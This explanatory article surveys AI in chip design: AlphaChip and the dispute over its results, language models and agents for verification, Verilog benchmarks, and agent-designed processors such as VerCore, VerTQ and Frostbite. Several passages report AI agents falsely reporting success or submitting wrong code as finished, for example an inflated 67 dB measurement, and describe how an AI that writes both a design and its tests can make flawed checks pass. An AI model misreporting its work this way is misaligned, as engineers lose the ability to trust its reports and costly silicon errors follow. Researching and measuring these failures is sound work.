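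### AlphaChip: placing blocks as a game

AlphaChip works on a later stage, physical layout. A chip contains large ready-made components called macros, many of them blocks of memory, as well as millions of standard cells. Where the macros go affects how long and crowded the wires are and how quickly signals arrive.

Google treated placement as a game played on a grid laid over part of the chip. On each turn, the agent places one macro. After the last macro, a conventional program positions groups of standard cells around them, and the game ends with a score based on estimates of wire length, wire crowding and component crowding. Lower estimates earn a higher reward. The agent gets no useful score along the way, so it has to finish a whole layout to find out whether its early moves were good. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) identifies this as a reason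 AlphaChip needs so many training examples.

Google released its AlphaChip layout method in 2020 and published it in *Nature* in 2021, claiming that in under six hours it could produce layouts as good as or better than those of human experts. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), written by three of the method's developers, lists 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium, the sixth generation. Google taped out these chips between August 2020 and October 2022, and later used seven AlphaChip layouts in its Axion processor. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that AlphaChip's layouts had shorter wires than the TPU team's placements and improved with each generation.

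These deployments show that Google's engineers found the layouts good enough for expensive products, but not how much worse the TPUs would have been with other layouts. Goldie and colleagues describe a comparison from May 2020 in which engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing where they came from. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program 13 to 4, with three ties, and another 15 to 1, with four ties. It also came first more often than the human experts. But Google hasn't released the layouts, and the developers say the software licenses forbid a public comparison.

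### The dispute over AlphaChip

Researchers elsewhere have had trouble reproducing these results. Andrew Kahng of the University of California, San Diego, who also worked on the gear-ratio study, tested the method with colleagues in 2023 and found that it performed worse than human experts and well-tuned simulated annealing. An internal Google study had already reached a similar conclusion about annealing. Igor Markov, a co-author of that study, drew on both studies in a critical review in *Communications of the ACM* in November 2024, which alleged questionable research practices in the *Nature* paper.

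Goldie and colleagues reject the accusations. They say a Google committee refused to publish the internal study because its data didn't support its conclusions, and that Markov failed to disclose his part in it or his job at Synopsys, which sells competing software. After an investigation and a second round of peer review, *Nature* upheld the paper in 2024 and published an addendum. An editor told the developers there was "little that actually needs correcting".

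Their technical objection was that Kahng's test hadn't used AlphaChip properly. Mainly, it left out pre-training, in which the agent practices on other blocks before placing a new one. They argued that this was like judging a Go program that has never seen a game. On one open processor design, they found that an agent without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one produced in six. They also objected to the test's smaller amount of computing, short training and old manufacturing processes.

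Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, have since addressed most of these points in a version revised to November 2025:

| | Google's *Nature* paper | First outside test | Updated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 TPU blocks | None | Google's released model, trained on 20 TPU blocks |
| Programs collecting practice games | 512 | 26 | 256 |
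| GPUs | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Process nodes | 7 nm or finer | 45 and 12 nm | 45, 12 and 7 nm |

They also doubled the training length. To address the remaining difference in computing power, they cite Google's own follow-up work, which suggests that more collecting programs speed up training but don't improve the final layout.

The updated test covers three open chip designs, each on three manufacturing processes. Annealing had the best score on AlphaChip's own measure in six of the nine cases, and shorter finished wires than the pre-trained AlphaChip in seven. On the two larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip overall in five of six cases. AlphaChip's signals met their deadlines better than annealing's in more than half of the nine cases, an advantage the paper's conclusions don't mention. This matters because a late signal can force engineers to lower a chip's clock speed.

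Conventional software also needed much less computation. For one large design on the 45-nanometer process, AlphaChip took 64 hours on eight GPUs and hundreds of processor threads, while annealing took 11 hours on a single server. A commercial program from Cadence took about 20 minutes and produced shorter wires and better timing than either.

AlphaChip's scoring may explain part of its poor performance. Cheng and colleagues took 30 layouts of one design and compared the agent's score with measurements of the finished circuit. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relationship, the score's correlation was 0.40 with wire length, 0.32 with power and less than 0.1 with timing. The sample included only layouts with fairly good scores, which tends to weaken a correlation, and Goldie and colleagues had objected to a similar cutoff in the first test. Still, PrefixRL's results with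 its simple formula also suggest that a quick score can be a poor guide to the finished circuit. An adder takes 35 seconds to synthesize, so PrefixRL could measure the real result after every move, but a full layout takes far too long for that.

The main remaining disagreement is whether AlphaChip performs better on Google's own blocks than on open designs. Google's engineers have the TPU blocks, their own way of using the tool and years of practice with it. Outsiders have the released model and code, but they cannot fully inspect two parts of the program that are available only in compiled form. Google says a separate internal team reproduced the *Nature* results before the code was released, and that the chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its own products. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful outside reproduction published in a journal or at a conference.

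AlphaChip may well have helped Google's TPU team, but other methods might have helped as much or more. The public evidence supports using automated placement, but not the claim that reinforcement learning is the best way to do it. Nvidia took a different approach in 2023 with AutoDMP, which Dally's slides describe. It uses machine learning only to tune the settings of DREAMPlace, a conventional placement program that runs on GPUs. According to Nvidia, DREAMPlace can position a block of 10 million cells in as little as five minutes, compared with nearly four hours for standard software. Google's developers now recommend DREAMPlace for placing the standard cells in AlphaChip's layouts.

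In more recent work, researchers are still looking for a better reward. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* proposes learning it from experts' finished layouts, because good placement also depends on things like power delivery and electrical behavior that are hard to capture in a simple formula. Such a system would start from human skill instead of learning everything by trial and error.

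### Ricursive Intelligence

Goldie and Mirhoseini founded Ricursive Intelligence in 2025 to apply AI to the whole of chip design. Peddie's *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design* reports that the company wants to cut the process from years to weeks. By January 2026 it had raised $335 million at a valuation of $4 billion and had fewer than ten employees. Lightspeed, one of its investors, describes the company's goal in *Ricursive Intelligence* as "closing the loop between AI and the hardware that fuels it" and speeding up progress toward superintelligence. *Investing in Ricursive Intelligence*, by three Lightspeed partners (Chahal, Mhatre and Cader, 2026), says that faster chip design would let developers create AI models and chips together.

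The case for Ricursive Intelligence rests largely on its founders' work at Google. Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future* credits them with using AI on four generations of TPUs and cutting floor planning, the placement of a chip's large blocks (macros), from months to hours. TechCrunch says the work takes people a year or more. But in tests by Cheng and colleagues, experts placed the macros for each design in under 12 hours. Those designs were smaller than a whole TPU, and a company has to redo its layouts as the RTL changes. The longer figures may therefore describe a full project, and AI saves much less time on a single placement run.

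Even if floorplanning were instant, engineers would still have to design the architecture, write the RTL and verify the chip, so Ricursive needs tools that do much more than AlphaChip to keep its promise to design chips in weeks. The best test of those tools would be a finished chip with a published schedule.

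## Design verification, the longest stage of design

Faster floorplanning does not speed up verification, which Dally called the "long pole" on the way to tape-out. Verification is hard because nobody can test everything a chip might do. A 64-bit adder like the ones PrefixRL designs has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a billion pairs per second would take about 10^22 years. Adders are an easy case because they have no memory. Most circuits behave differently depending on what their flip-flops hold, and a block with only 300 flip-flops has 2^300 possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Many of those states can never occur, but it is hard to work out which.

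Errors are also expensive to fix after manufacture, since a new stepping, or revision of the chip, takes months. Errors that customers find first are worse. In 1994, Intel took a $475 million charge over Pentium processors that sometimes divided incorrectly because a lookup table lacked a few entries.

### Simulation, emulation and proof

In simulation, a program computes the chip's signals at each clock cycle. Engineers place the design in a testbench, which contains stimulus (the inputs that drive the circuit) and a checker that compares the outputs with the correct ones. They can inspect any signal inside the design, which helps them trace a failure to its cause, but simulating a whole GPU is very slow.

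Engineers track coverage, the share of listed situations that the tests have reached, to decide when they have tested enough. Coverage doesn't measure whether the checker would have noticed a wrong result, so a testbench with no checker could still reach 100 percent.

Emulators run the design much faster, and so do prototypes built from FPGAs, chips whose logic engineers can reprogram. Both are fast enough to run real software, so they can expose errors that take billions of cycles to appear or that involve hardware and software together. However, engineers see less of what happens inside the design. In April 2026, Siemens (2026) announced that its FPGA system had captured trillions of cycles of an Nvidia design in days. Knowles (2026), in *Siemens, NVIDIA hit chip verification milestone for AI*, reports tens of trillions. A finished chip running at 2 gigahertz completes ten trillion cycles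 in under an hour and a half, so even tens of trillions cover only a few hours of its operation.

Formal verification uses mathematical proof instead of test cases. An engineer writes down a property, for example that a memory controller never grants two requests at once, and a program tries to prove it for every possible sequence of inputs. The program may find a proof or a counterexample, but on large circuits it often runs out of time or memory, so engineers mostly use it on single blocks. A proof covers only the properties that engineers thought to write down, and it relies on assumptions about the inputs the block will receive from the rest of the chip.

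Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes how a chip can still fail when its parts interact under real conditions, even if every block is correct, coverage is complete, the properties are proved and the software runs in emulation. Different teams may have checked the firmware, power management and security features separately, without writing down what each team assumed about the others.

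### Late projects and faulty first chips

The best public figures come from a survey by the Wilson Research Group and Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design software. According to Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), verification takes roughly half of project time and most projects are behind schedule. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* reports that 75 percent of projects in the 2024 survey were late, compared with about two-thirds historically.

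First-silicon success, meaning the first manufactured version of a chip is good enough for production, has become rare. Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* reports a rate of 32 percent in 2020, 24 percent in 2022 and 14 percent in 2024. The rate was 5 percent in 2026, according to Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), and the overwhelming majority of respondents needed several versions.

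The older figures aren't fully comparable, because in 2024 the survey changed how it recruits participants. The fall since then is harder to dismiss. Of the 604 participants in 2026, 320 worked on custom chips rather than FPGAs, so 5 percent is about 16 people, while the 2024 rate would have given about 46. The large number of participants who design processors and AI accelerators may have lowered the result. Siemens also benefits if verification looks difficult, though its chief verification scientist, Harry Foster, says the data don't establish a cause. Logic errors remain a major reason for new versions, but respondents also blamed firmware, power, clocking and security.

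These averages may not describe Nvidia. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* reports that the fall up to 2024 was especially large among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, such as carmakers and cloud operators. Verification also overlaps with writing the RTL, so half of project time isn't necessarily half of the critical path.

The survey suggests that AI could save time either by getting a design to tape-out sooner or by finding an error that would otherwise have forced a new stepping. Since a stepping takes months, catching one more serious bug could save more time than finishing the tests several weeks early.

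### ChipNeMo and BugNeMo

Nvidia's language models help with the parts of verification in which people read documents, write scripts and sort bug reports. In *ChipNeMo*, Liu, Ene and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 70 billion parameters in addition to the two small versions. It was trained on about 24 billion tokens (word fragments), mostly from inside the company. This took 20,500 GPU-hours, or just under a week on 128 A100s, and used less than 1.5 percent of the computing originally needed to train Llama 2.

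A short second round of training taught the models to answer questions instead of continuing text. For the chatbot, a search program finds relevant passages in Nvidia's design documents and adds them to each question, which makes invented answers less likely.

Liu and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter ChipNeMo model on three jobs. Designers wrote 88 questions about specifications, tests and internal tools. Human graders gave ChipNeMo's answers an average of 6.0 out of 7, higher than those of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. ChipNeMo also wrote simple scripts for chip-design software correctly more than 70 percent of the time. GPT-4 scored close to zero on scripts for one of Nvidia's internal tools because it had never seen the tool's commands.

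For the last job, the models summarized 30 long bug reports for engineers and for managers, and suggested who should deal with each bug. GPT-4 did better on all three tasks, even though it had no training on Nvidia's data. Summarizing a bug report takes general reading skill more than inside knowledge, so this job should get easier as language models improve, unlike the jobs NVCell and PrefixRL do. BugNeMo, the second model Dally named, presumably grew out of this work. The graders rated the quality of the answers but did not measure whether engineers fixed bugs sooner.

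### Faster simulation and verification agents

After every fix, engineers must rerun their simulations. In 2021, Nvidia described GATSPI, a program that simulates a chip's logic on GPUs over 1,000 times faster than commercial tools on CPUs. A job that took a day finished in seconds. But GATSPI works on the finished network of gates, mainly to estimate power. Most verification happens earlier, on the RTL. In RTL simulation, each step depends on the one before, and activity moves irregularly around the design, so the work is hard to spread over thousands of small GPU cores. More than four years later, Nvidia still listed logic simulation and formal verification among the jobs that depend heavily on CPUs.

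The newest tools try to speed up the work people do. On July 26, 2026, at the Design Automation Conference, Synopsys and Cadence, two leading sellers of EDA software, presented verification agents that can run on Nvidia's open language model Nemotron 3 Ultra. For its version, Synopsys (2026) describes a master agent that reads the specification, the design and the existing tests, and divides the work among specialized agents. These agents write a test plan, run the tests, trace failures to their causes and add tests for situations not yet covered, and they repeat these steps until coverage reaches its target.

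Synopsys claims that its agent reaches validated RTL up to 50 times faster and improves coverage by 20 percent. A footnote describes the baseline only as traditional workflows without the company's product. Cadence's *The Autonomous Chip-to-System Engineer Has Arrived* (2026) says that its ChipStack agent, which can run hundreds of simulations at once, does five weeks of work in less than a day, a speedup of more than 40 times.

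Five weeks is far too little time to verify a whole GPU, so Cadence's example must be a single block or one round of checking. Neither company names the design it used. Some of the gain probably comes from agents working through the night and following many leads in parallel, which is an advantage but requires more computing and software licenses. In July, customers were still evaluating Synopsys's agents, which the company planned to release in the second half of the year.

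Engineers already use AI in verification, but mostly for separate tasks. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8 percent of respondents said they use AI beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0 percent described it as broadly integrated. The survey counted older machine-learning methods as well as language models. Respondents named poor data, lack of trust, and difficulty connecting AI to their existing tools as the main barriers, rather than cost.

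### Using Vera to design Rosa

Simulation still depends on CPUs, so Nvidia now runs much of it on CPUs of its own. It uses Vera, its current 88-core data-center CPU, to simulate, formally verify and lay out parts of future chips, including Vera's successor, Rosa, due in 2028. *Nvidia Accelerates Chip Engineering With AI Agents* (Burt, 2026) reports that the 1.5-fold gain Nvidia announced for the simulator VCS and the formal tool Jasper comes from early tests against AMD's Epyc processors. The article calls the AMD chips "Torrent", presumably a mistake for Turin, a generation AMD launched in 2024.

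Nvidia claims "up to" 1.5 times the speed on selected workloads, and ChannelLife US notes that the company didn't disclose the full range it tested. At that speed, a 12-hour simulation takes eight hours, so an engineer who starts it in the morning can act on the result the same day. If it starts in the evening, the result is ready by morning at either speed. Vera helps most with long single runs that can't be split up. For the thousands of independent tests that engineers repeat after each change, Nvidia could get a similar benefit by buying more AMD servers.

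This is a small working instance of the loop. If Rosa were another 1.5 times as fast, the combined speedup would be 2.25 times. But the link doesn't depend on AI, and a faster CPU shortens only the computing time, not the time engineers spend deciding what to test and working out why a test failed. AMD's processors also improve, so part of the gain would have come anyway.

### How well models handle hardware code

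Faster computers and better-organized agents are of limited use if the language model can't write correct hardware code. Nvidia's researchers built a benchmark for this in 2025, described by Pinckney, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems*, and usually called CVDP. About 35 hardware engineers wrote the problems, and 783 survived quality checks. On older benchmarks, language-model agents already solved up to 94 percent of the problems. On CVDP's code-writing tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the models that Pinckney and colleagues tested. It solved 34 percent, and its results varied greatly with the kind of work:

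| Single-attempt task | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | 53% |
| Writing RTL from a specification | 48% |
| Modifying existing RTL | 45% |
| Writing test inputs | 25% |
| Writing assertions (properties to check) | 19% |
| Writing checkers | 6% |

The model was much worse at testing hardware than at designing it. The figure for checkers is uncertain because the same model scored 23 percent in a single run before the researchers filtered out unclear problems. But every model they tested did badly on this task. The testbench code was often invalid.

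Errors in the RTL could be subtle. In one example, a model wrote a sorting circuit that updated its counter one clock tick late after each pass. A list of N items needs N passes, so the circuit took N ticks longer than the specification allowed. This delay matters because another circuit on the chip may be designed to read the answer at an exact tick, though it would hardly matter in software.

Scores were higher by March 2026. *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (Yubeaton, Garg and Hegde, 2026) reports 58.6 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the single-attempt problems, 50.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 49.7 percent for GPT Codex-5.3. These scores probably exclude test writing, the models' weakest subject. The test-writing tasks need commercial software, and the percentages fit a set of 302 problems, close to the 305 in the categories that don't need it. Without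 those tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 2025 average is about 43 percent, which is a better baseline than 34 percent. Models still got noticeably better at writing RTL in nine months.

Yubeaton and colleagues also let the models work as agents that could read files and compile and simulate their code. On the harder problems meant for agents, this raised Claude's score from 36.7 to 43.5 percent and GPT's from 42.0 to 45.7, but lowered Gemini's from 47.4 to 42.4. With stricter instructions to read every file, plan first and check afterward, Gemini's score recovered to 47.6. Additional checking tools made little difference.

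In May, *Trace2Skill* (2026) compared two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on 24 CVDP problems. Each solved 12. Together with a simpler agent, they succeeded in 13 of 18 attempts at writing RTL from a specification, but only 8 of 18 at fixing bugs and 7 of 18 at modifying existing code. The sample is small, but the weaker results matter because a new GPU reuses a lot of code from the previous one. Later models probably do better, but larger design jobs still seem difficult, since the best agent scored 16.6 percent on Nvidia and ChipAgents' deliberately hard test in October.

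Specialized training helps here, as it did with cell layouts. For *ACE-RTL*, Deng, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 1.7 million RTL examples, including many with deliberately added bugs. This model writes the code, a simulator tests it, and a general model (Claude 4 Sonnet) uses the errors to suggest a repair. If the same failure keeps recurring, the system discards the code and starts again. Its pass rate on CVDP was up to 41 percentage points higher than those of the systems it was compared with. In July, NVIDIA (2026) announced that Nemotron 3 Ultra with ACE-RTL led the open models on CVDP, but gave no score.

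### Cheaper proofs

AI is also reducing the work needed for formal proofs of software, as Anthropic argues in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026). Such proofs used to take experts years, and verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

AI is well suited to writing proofs because a conventional program checks every step, so nobody has to trust the model. If proofs took less work to write, chip designers could formally verify many blocks that they now only simulate.

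A GPU is much harder to verify than a software library, however. A proof about a library may need to show only that the code can't crash with a memory error, which means much the same thing for every library. For a GPU, engineers have to define the right result for each instruction, which is a lot of work, and the definition can itself contain mistakes. Much library code also does one thing at a time, while a GPU runs thousands of operations at once, all competing for the same memory. Some of its worst bugs appear only when several rare events coincide. A proof about the RTL also doesn't cover supply voltage dips or late signals in the finished silicon.

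### When AI writes both the design and the tests

Suppose a specification says that halves round to the nearest even number, so that 2.5 becomes 2, but an AI model interprets this as always rounding halves up. If the model writes both the RTL and the checker, both will turn 2.5 into 3. The simulation will pass, and coverage can reach 100 percent. A formal tool can even prove that the circuit always matches the checker.

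Siemens (2026) proposes continuously validating design agents against deterministic tools, which give the same answer every time. This catches an agent that reports success on code that doesn't work, but it misses the rounding error because a simulator can only compare the design with the tests, and in this case the two agree.

Agents already let many errors past their own checks. In tests by Yubeaton and colleagues, 50 to 96 percent of failures, depending on the model and its setup, were cases where the agent finished normally but submitted wrong code. GLM-4.7, an open model, ran simulations in 97 percent of its attempts, yet only about 55 percent of its finished answers were correct. Only outside tests revealed these errors. Not all of them were shared errors, since an agent can also write weak tests or misread a result.

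ACE-RTL relies on outside tests even more directly. After each failed attempt, it receives the expected and actual signals from CVDP's tests, which people wrote and which the benchmark normally hides from models. Its scores therefore measure how well AI can repair a design when good tests already exist, and for a new chip somebody has to write those tests first.

Having a different model write the tests would help, but probably less than one might hope. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people independently write the same program, then ran each version on a million inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance, because people found the same parts of the problem difficult. Language models trained on much of the same text may well share even more mistakes.

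A better safeguard is a source of right answers that doesn't depend on the model's reading of the specification. Nvidia's engineers can run existing software on an emulated new GPU and compare the results with those from an older chip, which would expose the rounding error at once. This doesn't work for features the older chip lacks, such as arithmetic in a new number format, and those features have produced much of the progress in AI chips. For them, an architect still has to read the checker or the formal properties and confirm that they express what the chip is supposed to do. That is much less work than writing all the tests, but faster agents don't speed it up. If the architect misses the error too, it may not be found until bring-up, when fixing it can require a new stepping.

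The AI agent that designed a processor from a 219-word specification avoided much of this problem because the processor uses RISC-V, a public instruction set for which other people had already written reference models.

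## A processor designed by an AI agent from a 219-word specification

Dally wishes for a GPU designed from one prompt, and the processor VerCore is a small-scale version of that idea. Design Conductor, an agent built by the startup Verkor (misspelled "Verkoran" in *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*), designed it. The agent gives existing language models tools, a memory and a series of tasks. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) report in *Design Conductor* that the agent went from 219 words of requirements to a finished layout in 12 hours. VerCore runs at 1.48 GHz in simulation, but nobody has manufactured it.

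### From the request to a layout

Verkor's team asked for a 32-bit RISC-V core that handles basic integer instructions and multiplication, with a five-stage pipeline, which works on up to five instructions at once, each at a different step. The target was 1.6 GHz, with an average of at most 1.5 clock cycles per instruction. Within those limits, the agent had to get the highest possible score on CoreMark, a small standard benchmark. The team also gave the agent its main tools, Spike (a public program that imitates a RISC-V processor) and OpenROAD (an open-source set of layout programs).

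Design Conductor began with a written proposal that described each stage of the pipeline and what happens when an instruction needs a result that isn't ready. A subagent then reviewed the proposal. For the multiplier, the subagent traced seven situations, such as a multiplication next to a branch, one clock tick at a time. It approved the proposal with two major concerns and three minor ones.

Next, the agent wrote RTL and a testbench for each module and fixed the module until it passed. To test the whole processor, it ran the same programs on VerCore and Spike and compared their register writes and memory accesses. Whenever the results differed, it converted the recorded signals into a table and searched it with Python scripts. In one case, a program jumped to a new address after the processor had fetched the next instruction. VerCore should have discarded that instruction but executed it,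 which changed the wrong register. The agent traced the error to the logic that clears the pipeline after a jump.

Once the test programs passed, the agent used timing reports from the layout tools to revise the RTL. It built some versions that lose one clock cycle when a program branches and others that lose two. The one-cycle versions have to fit more logic into each cycle, which can force a slower clock. Design Conductor took the variants to layout and found that the one-cycle design was fast enough. Engineers usually have to choose between such designs earlier, from experience and estimates, because finishing every variant takes too much work.

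### What the 12 hours leave out

Nobody helped during the run, and Verkor's team ended it after a certain number of tokens. But the team had to write the request very carefully, because without the limit on cycles per instruction, Design Conductor sometimes produced a much slower processor. Verkor evidently ran the agent more than once to learn this, and the 12 hours presumably don't include those attempts.

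The models also made mistakes that an experienced designer wouldn't. They sometimes treated Verilog as if its lines ran one after another, like ordinary software, and in one case the agent concluded that fewer dependent lines of code would make the circuit faster. The models eventually corrected these errors using timing reports, but this took extra tokens. Krishna and colleagues conclude that experienced architects still need to guide the agent. A production-ready chip would take five to ten experts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet*.

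Verkor hasn't published the cost in dollars. Tom's Hardware says the run used "many tens of billions of tokens", but in Verkor's paper that phrase describes chip design in general, so designing VerCore may have taken fewer. Thirty billion tokens in 12 hours is about 700,000 per second, which is plausible only if many sessions ran in parallel and mostly reread text they had already processed, which model providers charge less for. Thirty billion tokens would cost $15,000 at an assumed average of 50 cents per million, or $150,000 at $5 per million.

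Verkor contrasts this with leading-edge chips, which cost over $400 million and take hundreds of engineers 18 to 36 months, but this processor is too simple for that comparison. A chip designer commented under the Tom's Hardware article that a design this size is a job for one or two people. Finishing it in 12 hours still saves a lot of time, but probably weeks or months rather than years.

### How good the processor is

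VerCore scores 3,261 on CoreMark, which Krishna and colleagues compare to the score of a 2011 Intel Celeron SU2300 running at 1.2 GHz. The comparison makes VerCore look closer to the Celeron than it is. Unlike the Celeron, VerCore has no floating-point arithmetic and no caches, the small fast memories that keep a processor supplied with data, and CoreMark hardly tests the memory system. Verkor calls VerCore "Linux-capable", but so far it has only run a reduced version of Linux in simulation.

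Dividing the score by the clock speed gives about 2.2 points per megahertz. VexRiscv, an open-source RISC-V core, gets 2.57, according to figures collected in *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (Itoh and Kadomoto, 2026). Differences in compilers and memory make this a rough comparison, but it suggests that VerCore does no more per clock cycle than VexRiscv.

The clock speed is also uncertain. TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* explains that the layout uses ASAP7, an academic model of a 7-nanometer process that Arizona State University developed with ARM Research. No factory makes chips with it. Verkor says the layout is ready for tape-out, but the company would have to redo it under a real factory's design rules.

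### VerTQ: from a processor to part of an accelerator

Engineers have published many RISC-V processors, and the five-stage pipeline is a textbook design, so the models may have learned much of VerCore from their training data. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) called this objection "specious" in their May paper, *Design Conductor 2.0*. They also gave a better answer, a design called VerTQ for which they knew of no existing hardware.

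VerTQ implements TurboQuant, a method from Google for compressing the KV cache, the intermediate results that a language model stores while it reads and writes text. The compression reduces memory use by a factor of 4.3. VerTQ would sit between a processor and its memory, where it would compress the data and do some of the model's calculations directly on the compressed data. Verkor gave the agent the TurboQuant paper, a software version and a request of about a page. The rebuilt agent, using models released in April, took 80 hours to choose an architecture, write and test the RTL, and lay out the design for an FPGA. VerTQ has 5,129 arithmetic units and would take up an estimated 5.7 square millimeters on TSMC's 16-nanometer process.

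Verkor reports the cost of this and three smaller designs relative to VerCore:

| Design | Token cost | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| VerCore | 1 | 1 (about 12 hours) |
| Floating-point adder | 2.1 | 0.75 |
| New function for a network switch | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Encryption circuit | 4 | 4 |
| VerTQ | 12 | 6.7 |

The adder is tiny, but it cost twice as much as the whole processor because the agent generated 918,000 test cases and tried many layout settings to reach a very high clock speed. The cost therefore depends heavily on how much checking and optimizing a design needs, as well as its size. Krishna and colleagues say the new agent can handle tasks 80 times larger. If they mean VerTQ, its cost rose much more slowly than its size, though better models probably account for part of that.

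Verkor simplified the job by telling the agent to leave out all error handling, which a data center needs. The agent tested a complete language model on VerTQ with only 64 tokens of text because few simulation servers were available, while real uses can involve tens of thousands.

VerTQ was also harder to check than VerCore. Spike gives the exact answer for every RISC-V instruction, but VerTQ rounds numbers differently from the software version, so small mismatches are normal. The agent had to investigate each mismatch to tell harmless rounding from a bug, and it found an error in the circuit that calculates exponentials.

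Krishna and colleagues say human review has become the main bottleneck. Wang (2026) writes in *Between Spark and Silicon* that agents can produce more candidate designs than engineers and verification tools can examine, and that generating them faster may then even reduce the number of changes a team accepts. Even a short change can take a long time to check, because one line of RTL can alter the timing of a large part of a chip.

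### The distance to a data-center accelerator

Without caches, VerCore covers 2,809 square micrometers, a square 53 micrometers wide. About 285,000 copies would fit in the area of an H100, and even VerTQ would take up less than 1 percent of that area. Much of a GPU consists of repeated units, so the design work doesn't grow in proportion to area, but supplying all those units with data does get much harder.

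VerCore connects to external caches through two 32-bit interfaces. At 1.48 GHz, each can carry at most about 6 gigabytes per second. Rebellions' Rebel-Quad, a commercial accelerator, connects four dies to 144 gigabytes of HBM and moves 4 terabytes per second, according to All About Circuits. Accelerators also have to exchange data with one another, and Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX rack links 256 chips with a combined bandwidth of 640 terabytes per second, or 2.5 terabytes per second per chip.

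These connections rely on analog circuits, which work with continuous voltages instead of ones and zeros and are sensitive to the position of each wire. In *The Era of Vibe Tapeout*, Yoshioka (2026) had three agents, all running Claude Sonnet 5.5, design an analog-to-digital converter on an open 130-nanometer process. Fast network receivers often contain such converters, but theirs run thousands of times faster than this one.

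All three designs met the specification until the simulation included the electrical effects of the wires. Signal quality then fell by 8 to 13 decibels, which means 6 to 20 times as much error relative to the signal. One agent, which had received a cleaned-up version of an older design, fixed the problem and met every requirement in 19 hours without help. Another, which started from the specification alone, never did, despite advice from Yoshioka and a stronger model. The third, which had to build simple models of each block first, needed 27 hours. Companies like Nvidia have plenty of older designs to supply, so the first agent's result may be more relevant to them.

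Yoshioka also found that agents sometimes wrongly reported success. One agent measured 67 decibels because its software had left out some of the interference between wires, and the correct figure was under 58. Such an error could be expensive at the newest nodes, where one set of masks costs over $30 million, according to an estimate by Krishna and colleagues.

Factories also keep their design rules confidential, so university researchers can't send those rules to a commercial model in the cloud. Yoshioka tried open models on local servers instead, using a commercial 65-nanometer process. The better one, Kimi K3, passed five of six tasks but failed the one that required finding the cause of a fault. Confidentiality is less of an obstacle for Google and Nvidia, which can run their own models.

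Verkor chose which of its designs to publish, so its results don't show how often an agent succeeds. *IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) tested six agents on 33 smaller tasks that run from specification to layout. Only 25.0 percent of the final digital designs and 35.2 percent of the analog ones met all the requirements. The agents often failed to anticipate how a change at one stage would affect another, or lost a working version while trying to improve it.

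### Other designs, and the chips that exist

In August, the startup Architect Labs announced Redwood, an AI accelerator for robots and drones. Two people wrote the architectural specification, and the company's AI system produced the RTL, tests and software in under two weeks. Redwood runs Llama and Qwen models on an FPGA at 250 MHz, so it has passed a harder test than VerCore did. Its projected performance per watt on a Samsung 8-nanometer process is 3.4 times that of Nvidia's small Jetson Orin Nano computer. Peddie (2026), in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, calls the project "a prototype and a projection".

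Architect Labs says it can regenerate and recheck the hardware within 48 hours of a change to the specification, except for runs on the whole chip, whose length depends on the EDA software. That exception would matter more for a large GPU.

The company went further in November with Frostbite, a processor with a new instruction set. Its design is based on interaction nets, which describe computation so that every step is local and every value has exactly one owner. According to Architect Labs' *Introducing Frostbite* (2026), AI developed everything from the instruction set to the final layout, and the processor has 4.59 times the performance per watt of a conventional core on 25 programs. People chose the programs and let the agents tune the design on ten of them (TechSpot, *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient*, 2026). On the other 15, the ratio was 3.83 (Downing,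 *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, 2026), so the ten tuned programs must have averaged close to 6.

Even 3.83 would be a big improvement, and the agents couldn't have copied a new instruction set from a published core. But the baseline is a fairly simple processor that executes instructions in order, and the figures come from tests before manufacture.

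Itoh and Kadomoto, at the University of Tokyo, kept a person in charge of goals and approvals while agents developed a RISC-V core that can reorder instructions and start three at a time. On an FPGA board, it scored 5.61 CoreMark points per megahertz, 12 percent more than the best published open-source core in their comparison, though it used over twice as much logic. One change to the branch predictor looked like an improvement in a short simulation of 10 benchmark repetitions, but made the processor 10 percent slower over 8,000 repetitions on the board. The slowdown began at repetition 238, when another predictor got stuck in a state that made the processor wait unnecessarily.

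Since presenting its verification agents in July, Synopsys has announced Autopilot, a platform with seven specialized agents (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). The startup Cognichip launched its own models for chip design in September. Its product chief says in Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times* that the models write and verify RTL for several possible architectures, from which engineers choose.

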